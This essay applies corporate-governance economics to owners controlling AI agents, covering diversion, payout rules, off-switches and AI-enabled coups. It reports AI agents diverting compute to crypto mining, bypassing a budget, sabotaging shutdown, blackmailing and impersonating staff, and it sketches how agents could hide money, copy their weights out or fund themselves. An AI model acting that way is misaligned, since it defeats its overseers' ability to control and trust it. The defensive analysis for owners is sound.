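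Bulgaria and Russia are extreme cases. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) estimates from 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries that control was worth 14 percent of a firm's equity on average. This fits Hanson's view that agency rents are usually modest. But the large rents in Bulgaria and Russia, even between people of similar ability, support Armstrong's worry about enforcement.

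### Which limits were missing, and what restored value

Minority shareholders in Bulgaria had almost no protection before 2002. They could not dismiss a controller who held 51 percent of the votes, and they could not easily sell, because the median company's shares traded only three times a year. A company that left the exchange no longer had to send them accounts. The law also let firms issue new shares for as little as their face value.

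Fixing only one of these protections would not have been enough. Shareholders already had a right to buy new shares, but as Atanasov and colleagues point out, they had little reason to use it because the controller could later force them to sell at an even lower price.

In 2002 Bulgaria began requiring companies that issued shares to give every shareholder a tradable right to buy them. Companies that wanted to leave the exchange had to offer to buy out minority shareholders at a price approved by a regulator. Minority shareholders had been buying almost none of the new shares, but after the change they bought roughly in proportion to their holdings. The price that controllers paid in freezeouts, relative to the company's sales, about quadrupled. Valuations rose sharply at the companies most at risk of tunneling.

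The new law probably caused much of this. It did not cover companies that had already left the exchange, and new share issues continued to dilute minority shareholders in those companies.

Reported profits, however, fell at the companies most at risk. Atanasov and colleagues suspect that insiders who could no longer dilute other shareholders took more of the profits instead. In their example, a company earns 10 percent on its assets, and its controller is likely to dilute and then freeze out the minority shareholders. Their formulas put its market value at about 42 percent of its assets. When the new law prevents the dilution and freeze-out, the controller responds by diverting a quarter of the profits. Reported earnings drop to 7.5 percent of assets, but market value rises to 75 percent. An owner who blocks one kind of diversion by AI agents should likewise expect them to divert more in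 other ways, and should check for this before concluding from lower profits that the new control is harming the business.

NBER's *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* summarizes research by Djankov and colleagues on what works against it across countries. They recommend that large transactions benefiting an insider be fully disclosed and approved by shareholders who have nothing to gain. In an AI-staffed firm, another copy of the same agent would not qualify as an approver, because it may have the same disposition.

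Yukos recovered for a different reason. Its market value rose from less than $200 million in 1999 to more than $20 billion by 2003, after it had begun to publish better accounts and pay dividends. Higher oil prices explain part of the increase. But its controlling owners held most of the shares and wanted foreign investors' money, so they gained when investors began to trust the company. An AI agent with no shares would not have that reason to stop taking from the company.

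### Whether human restraints apply to AI agents

Even where the law was weak, human insiders needed somewhere to put the money, had some fear of prosecution, and wanted wealth only as far as they could enjoy it. To see how these restraints affect an AI agent, suppose it values each diverted dollar at v dollars. The insider's formula becomes s = (v − a)/k, or v/k for an agent with no stake.

A loyal agent has a v of zero and diverts nothing. An agent with a v of 0.1 takes 2.5 percent of profits if k is 4. If k falls to 0.1, the same agent takes all of them, because diversion then costs so little that even a weak preference for it is enough.

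A human thief has to find an account or a company where investigators cannot reach the money, and this raises k. An AI agent that diverts money also needs a hiding place, since it can't legally own anything and would need a person, a company or a cryptocurrency wallet to receive the money. An agent that diverts computing power hardly needs one, because it can use the power at once on the firm's own machines.

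Prosecution restrains AI agents less than it restrains people, because no court can imprison a model. A court can punish the people who built or run it, and its developer can retrain it, but these threats raise k only if the agent expects to be caught and cares about the consequences. The law also did little to restrain insiders in Bulgaria before 2002, because much of what they did was legal.

The comparison is hardest for v, the enjoyment of wealth. An AI agent's v could be low because it has no use for luxuries, or high because resources help with its task. A task such as scoring higher on an evaluation has no natural point at which more computing stops being useful. Pinter's model assumes diminishing returns to diversion, but how quickly they set in depends on the agent, so we can't estimate v from experience with human thieves.

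### Documented diversion by AI agents

At least two AI agents have used their operators' resources without authorization. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of one of them, Alibaba's ROME. Its developers compared suspicious network activity with the model's logs and traced the activity to ROME. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the cost of the training.

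Nobody had asked for any of it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists the case among actions outside an agent's declared scope, and notes that a list of permitted destinations might have caught the connection, but only if the agent had used a tool that recorded where it was connecting. A control that covers only recorded actions leaves k low for unrecorded ones.

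The other case is much smaller. *RSIGym* (2026) presents an environment where AI agents try to improve AI systems on a fixed budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found a way to use other models without drawing on that budget, and checked its balance before and after each request to confirm that the budget was untouched. It made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, before a separate monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run.

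An owner can learn very little from these sums about how much an agent would take from a whole firm. The ROME case shows that an AI agent can divert resources to something unrelated to its work, but it does not show that the agent wanted wealth. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, can produce strange actions without any lasting goal behind them. The agent's purpose in the Opus 5 case is also unclear, because the run ended before it had submitted any work. However, the agent did test whether the budget would register the spending, as one would expect if it were looking for places where k is low.

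An owner can look for those places first by having a trusted person try to move a small sum through each available route, such as a new supplier, a second computing account, a loan guarantee or a contract with a related company. The owner would then record which attempts were noticed and how long that took. If most go unnoticed, the bottom rows of the diversion table are a better guide to how much insiders can take than the 14 percent cross-country average.

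### Waste without theft

An agent can cost its owner as much by wasting money as by stealing it. The firm in the running example makes a profit of 10 a year with faithful agents. If its agents spend an extra 10 a year on computing that produces nothing useful, the owner is left with nothing.

Waste can also exceed the firm's whole profit, which is the most an insider can take in the diversion model. Wasteful agents can run the firm at a loss until its cash is gone and then spend what it can borrow.

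A thief who expects to stay has some reason to keep the firm healthy, because there will be more to steal next year. An agent pursuing the wrong objective may have no such reason. Waste is also harder to trace. An investigator can trace stolen money back to the insider, for example by looking for a supplier the insider owns. But wasted money goes to real suppliers for real services, so the invoices are genuine and the bank statement matches the accounts.

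To catch waste, the owner has to check what the spending produced. One way is to cut a randomly chosen part of the agents' computing budget by half for a month and see whether anything customers pay for gets worse. If the firm spends 20 a year on computing and nothing changes when half of it goes, up to 10 a year may be waste. Some computing produces results only later, so the owner should repeat the test over a longer period before cutting the whole budget. Mandatory payouts would partly protect the owner against both theft and waste, since agents can't steal or waste cash that has already left the firm.

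## Limiting what agents control through debt and mandatory payouts

Economists have studied mandatory payouts mainly as a reason for companies to borrow, because debt payments force managers to part with cash.

### Free cash flow and the oil companies

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like this money back, but managers would rather keep it because a larger firm gives them more power, higher pay and more promotions to hand out. Managers therefore tend to spend it on growth that shareholders would refuse to fund.

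Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which gave oil companies large amounts of cash. Consumption then fell, leaving them with too many refineries and reserves. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion, but they kept looking for oil even though they found only about 60 to 90 cents' worth for each dollar they spent. They also bought unrelated businesses, including a retailer acquired by Mobil and an office equipment maker acquired by Exxon. Jensen ranks these purchases among the least successful of the decade, although he blames some of the failures on bad luck.

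Competition did little to stop this waste. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz, 2025) explains that managers whose firm has a reliable source of cash can waste a lot of it with little risk that the firm will fail.

Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them. Debt is a stronger promise because unpaid lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. But debt helps only if the firm passes the borrowed money on to its shareholders. In the studies Jensen cites, share prices rose by 21.9 percent over two days when companies swapped debt for shares. When companies sold debt and kept the cash, prices tended to fall. Taxes explain some of the gains from swaps, but Jensen argues they can't explain all of them.

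### What managers do with spare cash

Lawsuits offer a cleaner test than the oil boom, because a firm can win money without gaining a new use for it. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studied 11 companies that won or settled large suits, mostly over past events or discontinued products. After tax and legal fees, the median award equalled 22 percent of the firm's assets. These firms had poor investment opportunities, so most of the money should have gone to investors.

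The median firm did not raise its dividend. It borrowed more and spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won. DASA, which used to make telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and disposed of two of its three new businesses within two years. At the median firm, the top three executives' extra cash pay over the three years after the award came to 16 percent of the award.

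Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that managers waste cash partly to avoid such mergers, since a firm with a lot of cash attracts buyers. AI agents that wanted to stay in place might have the same reason to spend.

Eleven firms are too few to settle the matter, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings* (2007) estimates that investors value a dollar held by a poorly governed firm at only 42 to 88 cents. In a May 2005 draft of the study, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith adapt a method from Faulkender and Wang that measures how much a company's share price rises when its cash increases, after allowing for other changes. The data cover 1,958 American firms from 1990 to 2003.

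Their earlier estimates were 87 cents for firms without large institutional shareholders and 38 cents for firms whose managers had strong defences against takeovers. Firms with strong defences also used up more than half their excess cash within five years. An AI-staffed firm whose agents are hard to replace is probably more like these firms, although the estimates describe investors' expectations of human managers.

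### A fixed payment of 7 a year

The firm in the running example earns 10 a year with faithful agents. Suppose it must pay 7 a year to a lender or the owner, who takes control if the firm misses a payment.

Agents that divert more than 3 a year cannot make the payment, so they lose control within the year. Nobody has to work out what they did or trust their accounts. This is useful because, as Bolton (2014) explains in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, a contract cannot list every decision a manager might face. It can, however, leave the manager in charge while the firm pays and transfer control to the lender when it doesn't.

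The table shows the present value of the owner's loss if a faithful replacement costs 10. In the first three rows, the agents do no lasting damage to the business.

| What the agents take | Payment of 7 | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a year, indefinitely | Made every year | 30 |
| 6 a year | Missed in the first year | 15 |
| The whole profit of 10 | Missed in the first year | 18 |
| All the assets, before the payment falls due | Missed in the first year | Up to 100 |

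Agents that took 6 a year for ten years while reporting healthy profits would cost the owner 41 if there were no mandatory payment. When the payment is required, patient agents do more harm than greedy ones, unless the greedy ones strip the assets. The owner still needs other checks, such as bank records, to catch agents that take slightly less than 3 a year.

Payouts also help an owner who has no fallback. After ten years, the owner has received payments worth 43 in present value and keeps them even if the firm then becomes worthless. An owner who borrows 70 against the yearly payments and takes the money out immediately is safer still. But the lender then bears most of the risk, and will lend less if it expects the agents to misbehave.

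A higher payment would leave the agents less to take, but even faithful agents' earnings vary. If faithful agents earn 12 in a good year and 8 in a bad one, they would miss a payment of 9 and be removed in the first bad year, unless they had saved enough to cover the shortfall. They could always make a payment of 7, but unfaithful agents could then take 5 in a good year.

Control may also take longer than a year to change hands. Merton and Thakor note that Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganizing a bankrupt company, is slow on average and destroys a significant fraction of the firm's value. The existing managers usually stay in charge during the case. An owner who is owed the payment directly can arrange a faster response, such as cutting off the agents' access to the firm's bank accounts on the day they miss the payment.

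### When the threat to stop funding works

Lenders can also refuse to provide more money. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) analyzes investors who commit to stop funding a firm that performs poorly.

Suppose the firm takes in 30 a year and spends 20. The agents can hide the profit of 10, but the owner holds the 20 needed for next year's costs and releases it only after receiving 7 of that profit. If the agents pay, they keep 3 every year. Refusing would gain them an extra 7 once but lose them the 3 in every later year. If they discount future money at 10 percent a year, those later payments are worth 30 to them, so they will pay.

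But if the agents expect a 50 percent chance of being replaced each year even when they pay, the later payments are worth only about 2.5 to them, so they do better by refusing to pay. The threat therefore works only if the owner is likely to keep agents that pay.

Rivals can also exploit the funding rule. If a competitor started a price war that forced the firm to cut prices by a little over 10 percent, the firm's profit would fall below 7 and it would lose its funding, even if its agents were faithful. Bolton and Scharfstein conclude that investors should loosen the rule when they expect this, although a looser rule gives managers more room to misbehave.

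Agents may also try to borrow elsewhere. Hart and Moore's 1995 model shows how senior debt, which the firm must repay before other debts, can prevent this. Suppose the agents want to borrow 40 for a project that will return only 25. The existing business is worth 100, so the firm and the project together would be worth 125, and a new lender could safely provide the 40. If earlier lenders had first claim to 90, only 35 would be left, and the new lender would refuse. Senior debt of 70 would leave 55, enough for the new lender to fund the project. An owner should also watch for other forms of borrowing, such as buying computing on credit or signing long leases, and make sure none ranks ahead of the payout.

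Managers sometimes take on debt voluntarily. In *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment* (Zwiebel, 1996), they do this to limit their own future empire-building and avoid a challenge to their control. *Too Able To Commit* (Thomas and Wang, 2008) uses a simple version of the model to show when this fails.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year, and its manager enjoys running new projects whether or not they make money. He can always start a bad project that reduces that year's earnings by 4, and sometimes has a good one that adds 4. If the firm owes its creditors 7 that year, a bad project leaves it with 6 and it defaults. The creditors can then remove him, but this costs them 1.5, so they would get 8.5 from the next year's earnings of 10.

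- A manager who finds a good project 28 percent of the time would bring in about 8.2 next year. Creditors would remove him, so he avoids the bad project.
- A manager who finds one 35 percent of the time would bring in 8.8. Creditors would keep him, so he can start the bad project safely.

Debt therefore disciplines only the less able manager. Wang (2011), in *When Managers Can't Commit*, finds the same pattern when managers are entrenched. This is a serious problem for an owner of highly capable AI agents, because the more the firm needs them, the stronger the case for forgiving a missed payment. An owner could make their removal automatic after a default. In the example, removing the abler manager would cost 0.3, but a manager certain of removal would have no reason to default.

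### Borrowers that can fund themselves

A threat to stop lending is useful only if the borrower needs more money from the lender. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions, neither this threat nor the wish to keep a good reputation can make a small country repay its debts, so lenders must have some direct way to punish default.

The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

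1. A country in debt is due to pay its lenders more from now on than it will receive from them, in present value.
2. Suppose it stops paying when its debt is at its largest relative to its wealth. It can then save the money, or use it to buy insurance in advance.
3. These savings and insurance can provide everything that future loans would have provided, with some money left over.
4. The country is therefore better off defaulting, and lenders who foresee this will not lend.

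AI agents that can hold money could do something similar. In the funding example, suppose they save the 3 they keep each year and earn 10 percent on it. After three years they have about 9.9. In the fourth year they refuse to pay and keep the whole profit of 10, which brings their savings to about 21. They can then cover the next year's costs of 20 without the owner and keep 10 a year from then on. Raising the payment to 9 would delay this until the eighth year but not prevent it.

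At that point, refusing to fund the agents no longer limits the owner's loss, provided the agents can also pay suppliers and keep the customers, software and computers after they stop paying the owner. If they would lose the business by defaulting, they would still give up a future income worth 30 to gain 7 now. In that case, a direct sanction, such as taking back the computers, protects the owner.

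### Payout rules for AI agents

An owner can apply the same ideas to AI agents without borrowing from a bank. The available rules work in different ways.

- A spending cap limits how much agents can spend in a given period. Unspent money stays in the firm, so a large balance can still build up.
- An expiring budget returns unspent money to the owner on a fixed date. Agents can't save it openly, but they have a reason to spend everything before the deadline.
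- A compute allowance limits processor time in the same way. Agents can't store unused hours, but they may be able to sell them or use them to produce something they can keep.
- A cash sweep moves any balance above a set amount to an account that only the owner can use.

A sweep and a fixed payment work well together. In a good year, the sweep collects any profit in the account beyond the fixed payment of 7. It can't collect money that the agents diverted before it reached the account, but the fixed payment can reveal large diversions because the agents won't have enough left to make it.

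Frequent sweeps reduce how much cash the agents can control. Suppose customers pay the firm 2.5 a month and the agents may keep a balance of 2. With a monthly sweep, the agents control at most 4.5. With a yearly sweep, they could accumulate up to 32 by not paying the firm's bills.

These rules partly avoid the problem that an AI agent may not care about dismissal. Even if a missed payment doesn't worry the agent, it alerts the owner, and the agent can't waste money the owner has already collected. However, a budget covers only the resources it measures, and Claude Opus 5 got around a budget in the RSIGym experiment. An owner should therefore compare the agents' recorded spending with suppliers' bills and the computers' usage logs.

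### The cost of keeping agents short of money

Strict payouts can also block good projects, a trade-off Stulz analyzed in 1990. Managers who like to invest will always say they need more money, so shareholders can't tell when they really do. Leaving managers more cash lets them fund worthwhile projects in bad years, but it also leads them to invest too much in good ones.

Suppose the agents ask for 5 to fund a project that has a 40 percent chance of returning 8 and otherwise returns 1. The average return is 3.8, so an owner who can't tell good projects from bad should refuse them all, giving up a gain of 3 on each good one. If an independent expert could tell them apart for a fee of 0.5 per request, the owner would gain an average of 0.7 per request after paying the fee. This is a reason to make agents ask for extra money case by case, with someone other than the agents judging each request.

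Jensen likewise thought debt was most useful in firms that generate a lot of cash but have little room to grow, especially those that need to shrink. Fast-growing firms with good projects must keep asking investors for money, so investors regularly get to examine them. Jung, Kim and Stulz (1994), in *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, similarly argue that firms with valuable investment opportunities do better to raise money by selling shares. An owner should therefore set stricter payout requirements for an established billing operation than for a new product.

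Pressure to pay out cash can also make agents reckless. If they have 5 and owe 7, they may stake it all on an even chance of 8 or nothing. The bet loses 1 on average, but without it they are certain to miss the payment.

They may also save money at other people's expense, for instance by delaying repairs or not cleaning up pollution. One of the lawsuit winners, UNC Resources, closed its uranium and mining operations only after it received its award, and the environmental clean-up cost about 54 percent of the award. Blanchard and colleagues think firms may postpone such closures until they can afford them. A payout rule that takes all spare cash would make such delays more likely, and the owner might see only that the payments arrived on time.

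To prevent this, the owner can set aside money for safety and clean-up before calculating the payout, in an account that the agents can use only for those purposes. If this takes 1 a year, faithful agents have 9 left instead of 10. In a bad year, when they earn 8, they would have 7 left, just enough to cover the payout. The owner may then have to lower the payout to 6, which leaves more cash within the agents' reach.

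## Testing the hold of compute, legal standing and physical assets

Budgets and cash sweeps limit what agents can spend. Somebody also owns the computers they run on, the accounts they use and the buildings their firm occupies, and can threaten to take these away. Carrying out the threat often stops the agents, but it may leave the owner with only what the assets would sell for.

### What owning an asset lets someone decide

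Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that contracts always leave things out. They define owning an asset as having the right to make every decision about it that no contract has given to someone else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

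*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the plant needs coal with little ash, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine can charge a high price for cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere is expensive. If the plant had bought the mine, it could order the mine's manager to dig cleaner coal and replace her if she refused.

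Buying the mine helps the power plant only if somebody else could run the mine. Hart points out that an indispensable manager could demand a huge raise for supplying the cleaner coal, leaving the plant with very little gain. An owner who holds every computer in the firm but can't replace the AI agents is in the same position.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset. In its example, a chef on a luxury yacht could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with the skipper and the customer. He would get 80, so he doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 only with the customer, because the skipper is replaceable. He would get 120, so he learns it. People invest in pleasing whoever controls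 their access to the assets they work with. AI agents that wanted to keep running would have a similar reason to please whoever controls their computers, and that may not be the firm's owner.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that a firm can also give people power by letting them work with a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a group of clients. Someone with access can become valuable by specializing in that resource. Access can motivate people better than ownership because it brings power only to those who make the right investment.

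*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes how investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by limiting his pay. He left and took key executives and important clients with him. Rajan and Zingales think the directors should have paid attention much earlier to who reported to whom and who saw which clients. An owner who lets one group of agents handle every important customer makes the same mistake and can lose control in the same way.

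Nobody could own Saatchi's talent, but a firm can own a copy of the AI model its agents run on, unless it rents those agents from a vendor.

### What the owner gets by withdrawing the assets

Switching off the computers stops bad work but doesn't produce good work. If the owner in the running example can't replace the agents or run the firm without them, what remains would sell for 25, so the owner can lose at most 75.

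Hart gives an example of how a manager can exploit this. Some assets will earn $100 next year but would sell for only $60 today, and the manager owes the investor $80. Even if she has the money, she can refuse to pay and bargain the debt down to about $60, because the investor can't get more by seizing the assets. Similarly, agents that deliver 26 out of a possible 100 leave the owner no financial reason to shut them down.

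Shutting down may also have costs of its own, such as penalties for contracts the firm can no longer fulfil.

| Cost of shutting down | Owner keeps | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 15 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 or more | 0, with limited liability | 100 |

An owner's threat to shut down works only if the agents believe it. Suppose the agents deliver 50 and the owner demands 80. If they refuse, the owner must choose between accepting 50 and shutting down for 25, and will probably back down. The owner could make the threat believable by giving the shutdown switch to someone with firm instructions to use it if the agents refuse. But this is worth doing only if the agents are at least about 45 percent likely to comply, since otherwise the owner's expected result falls below the current 50.

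Like the threat of dismissal, a threat to shut down works only on agents that mind it.

### Who can switch off the computers

A firm that runs its own machines can stop any copy of an agent, and a firm that rents machines usually can too, as long as it controls the account. But a firm that buys a finished agent service may only be able to cancel the whole service. Hart and Moore treat this as the crucial difference between owning a supplier and hiring one, because an owner can dismiss individual workers while a customer can only drop the whole supplier.

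Suppose the agents that handle billing do poor work. An owner who can replace just those agents at a cost of 3 will tolerate a loss of up to 3 from them, while a customer who must replace the whole service at a cost of 10 will tolerate a loss of up to 10.

When a cloud provider controls the machines, it also decides whatever the contract leaves open. It may be slow to stop agents because it bills for their computing, or it may cut off a firm that wants to continue. A government may also be able to shut down an AI system. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties under a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 could include shutting down a companion chatbot and destroying data. The law covers only chatbots' behaviour with children, but it shows that a state can order a shutdown that the owner doesn't want.

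The right to switch agents off is no use if the agents control the switch. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The models tested are now old, and the experiments don't show how often agents would resist shutdown in ordinary work. They are still a good reason to keep the main account password and the power to cancel payment out of the agents' reach.

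An agent might also move to another computer before anyone acts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes about nine days, so an owner who hosts the model can delay the move considerably by limiting outgoing traffic. The limit does much less to stop the agent from sending its notes and passwords, which are far smaller. Another copy of the model, running elsewhere, could then use them to continue the work.

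### Whether an AI system can own anything

American courts don't treat AI systems as legal persons, so an AI agent can't own property or sue in its own name. If it diverts money to an accomplice, the owner can sue the accomplice, but the agent has no legal way to claim the money. But contracts that an agent makes for a firm often bind the firm, so the agent can still burden its owner with leases and debts, which reduce what the owner would keep after a shutdown.

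Lawyers have debated AI personhood for decades, and Kolt calls a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum the seminal work. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around the question of personhood using a limited liability company, whose owners are called members.

1. A person sets up a company as its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement requires it to act as a particular AI system decides.
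3. The person transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company that has property but no members.

Some state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this. Matthew Scherer rejected that reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Lynn LoPucki took the possibility of a company without members more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), and warned that such entities are hard to prevent because governments compete to register companies.

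Scherer's caution about the courts seems sensible, but an owner shouldn't rely on it much, because a company whose only member never reads the accounts is undoubtedly legal and would be nearly as useful to an AI agent as a company with no members.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Idaho and Utah laws bar any government entity from recognizing AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

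Oklahoma's House passed a bill on the legal status of AI by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The next month, Tennessee's legislature passed one that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, 2026). That wording wouldn't obviously block Bayern's method, because a company is a legal person but not a natural person. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do more to block it, since the bill would also stop AI systems from managing companies or owning property.

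The Regulatory Review objects that these laws are premature and too categorical. For an owner, the laws mainly make it less likely that a court in those states will one day let an agent keep what it has taken. They don't bind other states or countries.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for the opposite policy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think people would be safer if capable AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Without such rights, they argue, people and misaligned AI systems each have a reason to disempower the other first.

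To illustrate, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the payoff for mutual peace to 6, neither side gains by attacking first. But trade requires that AI systems can keep what they earn and enforce promises made to them.

Peace isn't guaranteed even then, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. And if the AI system could get a payoff of 8 by attacking alone, trade would no longer deter it. The proposal is therefore most promising while AI systems still gain more from trading with people than from overpowering them. The proposal would also weaken the owner's hold on its agents, since agents that can legally save money may eventually be able to fund themselves.

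### Businesses that need hands

An AI agent that runs a shop needs people for physical tasks such as unlocking the door. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, says robots aren't quite ready for this work. According to blooloop, the company's agent Luna therefore found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. Luna also hired a contractor to build furniture and full-time staff to run the shop, Andon Market.

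Andon Labs kept the legal powers for itself. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease, gave the AI manager Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The company, not Luna, employs the staff.

The limits of Luna's authority showed in August 2026, when it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

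Andon Labs also seems able to change the agent without closing the shop. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but a photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a tablet listing Claude Fable 5.2. Owners are supposed to have this kind of control, but this is an easy case. The shop had not made a profit by August, so Andon Labs would lose little by closing it. An owner whose agents earned most of the firm's income would find it much harder to carry out a threat to close.

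Human staff can protect an owner too, because each person an agent hires might refuse or report a strange instruction. If each does so 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a scheme that needs ten people has about a 65 percent chance that at least one will refuse or report it. The chance falls to 19 percent for a scheme that needs two people, and to zero for one that uses only obedient robots. Staff who have forgotten how to work without the agents can still refuse, but they may not be able to keep the business open.

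The law can require a person's involvement. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and would require a person to corroborate the result when an employer relied mainly on such a system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). How much this protects anyone depends on whether that person checks the decision or just signs it.

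### Working through someone who has the legal right

An agent doesn't need a legal right of its own if it can use somebody else's. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, for example, the company signed the lease, and its agent Mona then arranged permits, negotiated with suppliers and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that within two weeks Mona had also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

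Nothing suggests that Mona was trying to escape anyone's control, and Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. But the emails show that an agent may use a person's identity when it needs one. A bank or landlord that received similar emails might act on them, even though the agent had no authority to send them.

A willing helper is more expensive than a deceived one. Suppose an agent has diverted 20 and pays a person 3 a year to hold the money in his own name. He could keep the 20, because the agent has no legal standing to sue him. But if he expects the payments to continue indefinitely, they are worth 30 to him at a discount rate of 10 percent, so he has a reason to stay loyal. The 20 earns only 2 a year, so the agent must find the other 1 elsewhere. The lack of legal standing therefore makes hiding money more expensive but not impossible. An agent could reduce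 the cost by threatening the helper or convincing him that the money belongs to a legitimate client.

To make deception harder, the owner can tell banks, landlords and senior staff which decisions need confirmation from a named person. They should confirm by calling that person on a number they already have, because agents may control the firm's email and be able to imitate the person's voice.

### When the agents are the enforcers

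All these holds depend on somebody to enforce them, such as a court that recognizes the owner's title or a police officer who removes an intruder. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership covers only rights that nobody has "taken by force". In an army, a police force or a bureaucracy, the agents may be the ones who use force or decide whether to carry out an order.

Hart and his colleagues reach a related conclusion about private contractors. A prison contract can specify food and health care in detail, but it can't fully specify how guards should use force or how good the staff should be. A private company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards. They find the case for private maximum-security prisons weak, and reject private armies and police. A contract for AI guards would leave the same things unspecified, and whoever controlled the system would decide them.

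In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni model a ruling elite that needs an army to stay in power. An army strong enough to protect the elite can also overthrow it, so the elite may have to pay soldiers enough that they prefer their wages to a coup.

Paying soldiers to stay loyal can become unaffordable when a coup is likely to succeed. In a simplified example with invented figures, the state collects 100 a year, a successful coup gives the soldiers all of it, and a failed one leaves them with nothing. Soldiers who care only about average income will stay loyal for 20 a year if a coup has a 20 percent chance of success, but they would need 90 if the chance were 90 percent.

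Soldiers must also believe that the pay will continue. Acemoglu and his colleagues point out that a new democracy will want to reform a powerful army once it can, so soldiers may stage a coup first. If soldiers think the government is only 50 percent likely to keep its promise, the pay needed to keep them loyal doubles. The state then can't afford their loyalty once a coup is more than 50 percent likely to succeed.

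Highly capable AI forces could make that chance very high. They might also place no value on pay, in which case the government would have to rely on their disposition. The government also has no fallback like the 25 in the running example, because closing down its defences and selling the equipment would leave the country exposed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. AI systems that replaced them could remove that obstacle. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people gaining exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

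Perfect obedience doesn't solve this problem, because an army that obeys every order from a president will also obey an order to close the legislature. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups and outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties. Both measures depend on reliable tests of how the systems are disposed to act. Dividing command among several institutions would add people who could refuse, but it would help less if all the institutions' AI systems had the same hidden loyalty.

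### Who holds each off-switch

An owner can list the available switches before needing them. The firm in the running example has sales of $30 million a year, so a complete stop costs it up to $120,000 per working day.

| Off-switch | Who has to act | Cost of using it | How agents might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts and payment cards | The owner and the bank | Late bills, and up to 0.12 a day if work stops | Money already held by someone else |
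| Computers | The owner or the cloud provider | Up to 0.12 a day, plus any data without a backup | Machines rented elsewhere |
| Access to the model | The vendor, or the owner of a downloaded copy | 10 if a faithful replacement exists | Another copy of the model |
| Authority to sign contracts | The firm's directors | Delayed deals and possible penalties | A deceived employee or a hired helper |
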